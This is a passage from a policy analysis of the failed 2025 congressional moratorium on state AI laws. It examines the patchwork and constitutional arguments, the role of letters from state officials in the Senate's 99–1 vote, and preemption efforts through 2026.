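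The argument had some support among Democrats. Frazier and Thierer counted Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, as a proponent of a moratorium, although the state's attorney general was one of the four who led the letter against the proposed one.

Supporters worried most about small firms, which have fewer lawyers to keep up with the laws of fifty states. Haykel, who opposed the clause, agreed that preemption could in principle spare startups high compliance costs. But there is little evidence of how large those costs are. Meta told the White House in April 2025 that state rules would raise compliance costs, according to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. Frazier and Thierer wrote that reporting duties and audits "quickly add up" for smaller labs, but they gave no estimate. Supporters were probably right that the costs exist, but the public debate in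 2025 did little to show whether they were large enough to justify suspending hundreds of laws.

Another complaint was that one large state can set the rules for everyone. A developer that releases a single model nationwide may have to build it to satisfy the strictest state, and voters elsewhere have no say. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, argued that states should police harmful uses in their own markets instead of governing the national market. This is a fair objection to state laws on how companies develop models, but it has much less force against a San Francisco ban on using algorithms to set rents, which the city can apply to its own landlords.

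The same distinction matters for competition with China. Heavy rules on developing models could conceivably slow American labs, but a Montana law on election deepfakes seems unlikely to benefit China.

State officials answered the patchwork argument by pointing out that states copy one another, as they did with privacy laws. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, partly agreed. At an event covered by IAPP, he said the privacy patchwork was "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because the state laws shared concepts. He doubted that AI laws would line up as well, given that there had been more than 1,000 bills in six months and some of them touched on national security.

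Three state laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", models now give some evidence on who was right. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that California and New York both require developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they manage serious risks, and to report safety incidents. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

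The laws' similar design supports the states' case. It also weakens the argument about small firms, at least for this kind of law, since New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The differences between the laws support the case for preemption, but a company can deal with some of them by following the strictest rule. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet a 15-day deadline, though it may still have to file separate reports and check whether each state defines "incident" the same way.

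The Illinois audit is a bigger problem for the states' argument. An audit of a company's national operations would in practice reach well beyond Illinois, though no other state had chosen to require one. Frazier and Thierer correctly anticipated this direction in state law in June 2025, when they warned that bills in New York and Illinois would impose separate reporting rules and regular outside audits.

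The legislators' "laboratories of democracy" argument is also in some tension with the reply that states copy one another. Congress learns most from states when their laws differ, but those differences also make compliance harder for companies. The two arguments can both hold if states try different rules for a while and then converge. State laws on data breach notices did converge, but slowly. California passed its law in 2002, and the last states followed only in 2018.

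States have clearly acted faster than Congress. Three states had enacted frontier AI laws by July 2026, and in September state attorneys general were still urging Congress to regulate AI. It is less clear that state experiments inform federal law. For example, Congress has not passed a general breach notification law.

### Could Congress constitutionally do this?

Congress can preempt state law on subjects the Constitution lets it regulate, including interstate commerce. Most commercial AI is sold or used across state lines, so Congress has broad room to preempt. The Institute for Law & AI, which criticized the moratorium's drafting, has no doubt that Congress can preempt some state AI laws by statute. Goodman was more skeptical about purely local products, such as educational software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. But the clause covered only systems that had "entered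 into interstate commerce", and the Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to regulate local activity that substantially affects the national market.

The harder question is how Congress may preempt state law. California's legislators cited *Murphy v. NCAA* for the rule that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures (the anticommandeering rule). Under that decision, a federal statute can preempt state law only by restricting private people or companies or by giving them rights.

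Goodman thought the House moratorium was almost certainly unlawful for this reason. Omer Tene, a partner at Goodwin, also saw a tension between the moratorium and *Murphy*, because Congress would block state rules "absent any semblance of federal regulation" (Bracy).

*Moratoria After Murphy*, by Riggs, a law student at Yale, makes the best case on the other side, though Riggs thinks broad preemption without federal standards would be a bad idea. Riggs begins with the Airline Deregulation Act, which says a state "may not enact or enforce" laws related to airline prices, routes or services. The Court in *Murphy* treated that provision as valid, even though it sounds like an order to states, because it gives airlines a right to operate free of such laws. The AI moratorium could similarly have given companies a right not to face state AI rules. Riggs also found no Supreme Court case that struck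 down an express preemption clause because Congress had not added a regulatory scheme of its own.

This seems the better reading of *Murphy*, and the House text was easier to defend than a freeze on new laws alone, which would leave companies with different rights in different states, depending on which states had acted before the freeze. The House clause would have suspended enforcement of both old and new laws, much as ordinary preemption does. A court could still have ruled the other way, since Congress has rarely displaced so much state law while putting so little in its place. But the states' rights argument was stronger as a reason for senators to vote no than as a prediction of how judges would rule.

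The Senate version raised a different issue because it made the moratorium a condition of federal money. Congress can attach conditions to grants even where it could not give a direct order. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition has to be clear and related to the money's purpose, and the pressure must not amount to coercion.

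The Court found that Congress had exceeded the last of these limits in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused to expand Medicaid could lose all their Medicaid money, including funds for the existing program. Chief Justice Roberts noted that this could cost a state more than 10% of its entire budget, and called it "economic dragooning". The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* says it is unclear how far the decision changed the test in *Dole*.

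If only the new $500 million was at stake, as Cruz maintained, the condition was almost certainly not coercive, because states could have turned the money down. Whether it was coercive is less clear if the government could take back the original $42.45 billion. Bullock and Arnold thought the late-June draft allowed this for any state that accepted some of the new money and later broke the moratorium, even by accident. Cantwell went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, where she argued that states refusing the new money could lose their old grants too. Her example was Utah, which stood to receive $317 million.

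This resembles *NFIB* in one respect, because Congress would have been using money already promised for one purpose to obtain something else. Tech Policy Press pointed out that none of the states' existing broadband grants came with an AI condition, so the rules would have changed midway. But the amounts look more like those in *Dole*. Utah's $317 million was a one-time grant equal to about 1% of the state's roughly $30 billion annual budget. Size is not the only test courts use, however, and they have applied *NFIB* outside Medicaid. In September 2025, a federal court found immigration conditions on disaster relief and public safety grants coercive, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

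A challenge to the broadest form of the Senate condition would therefore have had a reasonable chance of success, but winning might not have ended the moratorium. In *NFIB* the Court removed only the threat to existing Medicaid funds and left the expansion optional. The same remedy would have let states choose between their AI laws and a share of $500 million, which is what Cruz said he was offering. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that had criticized the earlier draft, found that the 27 June revision addressed nearly all of its concerns about the original broadband money.

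## What part did the letters play in the Senate's 99–1 vote?

The letters probably helped defeat the moratorium, mainly because they showed early that many Republicans in state government opposed it. Their effect on the Senate vote is harder to judge. Press accounts do not name any senator whom either letter persuaded, and the 99–1 vote came only after a deal between two Republican senators collapsed overnight.

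### Opposition grows in June

Two days after the legislators wrote, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, told a House committee that she had changed her mind about the moratorium, according to *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025). She later threatened to oppose any final bill that contained it. The threat was serious because the House had passed the bill by a single vote.

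Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky came out against the clause in June, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*. The loudest Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act and had been trying since the previous Congress to pass a similar federal bill, the NO FAKES Act.

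On 18 June Blackburn and Maria Cantwell held an online press conference with two attorneys general who had signed the May letter, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Nick Brown of Washington. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), both men argued more carefully than the letter had. Skrmetti said that some traditional laws clearly covered AI-assisted price fixing, and that states would have "an argument" under the moratorium's exceptions, but he worried that companies would argue the opposite whenever a product had an AI component. Brown accepted that Congress could preempt state AI rules, but objected to it doing so without federal protection in place. He named three Washington laws that he thought the moratorium would block, covering political deepfakes, fabricated sexual images and forged digital likenesses.

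Cantwell's account of the event, the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, summarizes the attorneys general's letter, which it wrongly dates to after the House vote, and lists the 260 legislators among the moratorium's opponents.

Eight Republican state legislators held their own press conference on 26 June, hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Brandon Guffey, who had led the legislators' letter, said that if the moratorium passed he would first pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court", Pluribus News reported.

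The next day, 17 Republican governors (2025) wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Speaker Mike Johnson. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a White House press secretary in Trump's first term, led the group. The governors praised the rest of the bill and asked the two leaders to remove "one small portion of it". They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure law. They also used the legislators' phrase "laboratories of democracy" but mentioned neither earlier letter.

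Nine of the 17 governors came from states whose attorneys general had not signed the May letter: Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska and Wyoming. The governors' letter therefore added many of the states that had been missing in May. All 17 governors' states together had 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans. The letter arrived three days before senators began voting on amendments.

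### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a weaker moratorium (full text in Congressional Record, 2025). It would have lasted five years instead of ten and still applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million. They also added examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". The last example was plainly meant to cover the ELVIS Act.

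However, the exemption covered a general law only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". If Tennessee had sued a company for cloning a singer's voice, the state would have argued that the ELVIS Act was on the list because it protects a person's voice. The company could have replied that the burden was disproportionate because the act falls almost entirely on AI firms.

The Institute for Law & AI thought the company's argument would probably succeed, according to its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, a collection of reactions to the deal. A comma separates the burden test from the list, which suggests that the test applies to every item and not only to the last, "a body of common law". The institute added that common law is too general to burden AI disproportionately, so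 the test would make little sense if it applied to common law alone. This reading is reasonable, though Tennessee could reasonably have answered that Congress would hardly name voice protection as an exempt category and then take the exemption away in the same sentence.

Cantwell attacked the deal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She used one of the attorneys general's examples from May, state laws on automated dialing. Arkansas has had one since 1981. Such laws treat dialing by a machine differently from dialing by a person, so in her view they were not generally applicable and would be blocked. She also said that states would have to prove their laws imposed no undue burden. The amendment did not specify who had the burden of proof, but the states could have expected a lot of litigation either way.

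Child-safety groups, songwriters, unions and the National Conference of State Legislatures rejected the compromise on 30 June. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn abandoned it less than 24 hours after making it. She called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" in a statement quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Cantwell's office told Privacy Daily that Blackburn then approached Cantwell about a joint amendment to remove the moratorium entirely.

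### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

The Senate took up the moratorium after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz called up the compromise, withdrew it, and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, by voice vote. He said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". A voice vote would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Every senator except Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to strike the clause.

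Far fewer senators had firmly opposed the moratorium the evening before. By Monday night at least four Republicans were on record against it: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Susan Collins of Maine. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the clause, four Republicans would bring the total to 51, just enough to pass the amendment. With only three, the vote would have been tied and the amendment would have failed unless the vice president voted for it. Gross reported that Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were also expected to vote against the moratorium. In a close contest, therefore, 51 to 53 senators would probably have voted to remove it.

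Most of the other Republicans presumably saw that the clause was lost and had no reason to defend it on the record. Cruz himself voted to strike it, as did Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who supported a moratorium but told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable". Tillis cast the only dissenting vote, but it is little evidence of support for a moratorium. He opposed the whole budget bill, and *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, a commentary on the vote, explains that he was voting against every amendment on principle.

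Cruz said on the floor that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. That seems doubtful if Collins, Hawley, Paul, Moran and Johnson had all held firm, since five Republicans were enough to defeat it without her. But the new exemptions might have won some of them over. Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also thought it had a chance until a few hours before the vote (quoted in Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

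### Evidence that the letters mattered

In the debate itself, Blackburn came closer than any other senator to crediting state officials. She regretted that she and Cruz had found no compromise that would protect "our Governors, our legislators, State legislators, our attorneys general", and she mentioned House members who had raised concerns. She then pointed to federal inaction on technology, as both letters had. She cited neither letter, though, and had already complained for years about Congress's failure to pass her own technology bills.

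Cantwell's announcement of the result, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, names the 17 governors and 40 attorneys general among those who "rallied against" the proposal, but leaves out the 260 legislators. Cantwell would have voted against the moratorium anyway, so her mention of these officials shows that their letters were useful in argument, not that they changed her mind.

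There is also some evidence of direct contact between state officials and Republican senators:

- Skrmetti appeared with Blackburn on 18 June, and he endorsed her amendment in a statement that she published on 1 July, in Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).
- Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican state representative who wrote Texas's AI law, told Privacy Daily that he had objected to the moratorium directly to Senator John Cornyn and to Cruz's staff.
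- Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz and Cornyn to ask them to remove it, as reported in the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

Texas's attorney general had not signed the May letter. The Texas contacts do not seem to have achieved much, since neither of the state's senators was among the four declared Republican opponents. Two of the four, Hawley and Paul, represent Missouri and Kentucky, whose attorneys general had also declined to sign. Only Blackburn came from a state whose Republican attorney general had signed.

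Later claims of credit are much weaker evidence, because they came from opponents of the moratorium who had a reason to claim the win. In November 2025 the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025) stated that a bipartisan group of attorneys general had "successfully opposed" the moratorium. North Carolina's attorney general said they had "successfully defeated" it, in a release carried by NC Political News' *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban*. Sanders called the vote a "monumental win for Republican Governors", and the National Conference of State Legislatures thanked the Senate for listening to the conference's call.

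### Other causes

The most immediate cause was Blackburn's reversal. She brought the fourth Republican vote, and the compromise lost its co-author when she withdrew. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) attributes her change of mind largely to groups that pointed to the loophole in the burden test and warned that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists. The music industry had particular influence with her because it is a major industry in Tennessee. Blackburn would probably have opposed the original moratorium even if no attorney general had written to Congress.

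The Associated Press placed more emphasis on a campaign by conservatives who distrust large technology companies. The activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and said he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, also thought Republican hostility to "Big Tech" had decided the outcome. Trump's position was unclear. Cruz said the president had privately called the compromise "terrific", but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted that Trump never said anything specific about the ban himself. A firm public demand from Trump might well have persuaded some Republicans to keep the clause, especially since two of his technology advisers and companies such as Microsoft and Meta wanted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's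 Tax Bill* (2025).

Fear of losing broadband money also influenced the vote by giving senators from rural states a second reason to dislike the moratorium. Axios reported on the day of the vote that Republicans had objected both because they valued their own states' AI laws and because the pause put popular internet grants at risk. The governors' letter never mentioned the money, although governors would have had to run the broadband programs. By late June, the funding was probably a secondary concern for them.

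The governors probably had more influence on Republican senators than the attorneys general or legislators who wrote earlier. The governors were all Republicans, they supported Trump's bill, and they wrote while votes were still undecided. But the earlier groups had spent weeks making opposition to the moratorium respectable for Republicans, which may have made it easier for the governors to sign. This is the most plausible way the letters affected the result, although nobody has shown that it happened.

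### Later attempts at preemption

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought to put preemption into the annual defense bill. State officials wrote new letters, and the sponsors dropped the proposal. The table compares these letters with the earlier ones and with a letter from June 2026.

| Letter | Signers | Republicans | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
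| Attorneys general, May 2025 | 40 | 15 | Reject the moratorium |
| Legislators, June 2025 | 260 | 130 | Keep preemption out of the budget bill |
| Attorneys general, November 2025 | 36 | 11 | Reject a ban and develop federal rules with states |
| Legislators, November 2025 | 280 | 103 | Keep preemption out of the defense bill |
| Legislators, June 2026 | 203 | 98 | Reject a three-year preemption |

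The November figures come from the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* and from MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. MacKenzie's party totals add up to 280, not the 290 in the headline. Both groups of signers had become less Republican, yet preemption failed again, so the number of Republican signatures is evidently a poor guide to the outcome.

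Letters to Congress could do little about Trump's next step, a December 2025 executive order, because he needed no votes for it. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told agencies to withhold some funds, including broadband money, from states that kept "burdensome" ones. Court challenges were under way in June 2026, according to Senator Michael Moore's office (*203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

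The same release announced the letter against the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would preempt only state laws on AI development, for three years, as part of a federal framework. This partly addressed the complaint that Congress offered nothing in return, but the state legislators wanted comprehensive federal protections first. By September, attorneys general from 23 states were themselves asking Congress for regulation.

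By early December 2026 Congress had still not preempted state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus in September and a president still opposed to regulation. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to remain but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.
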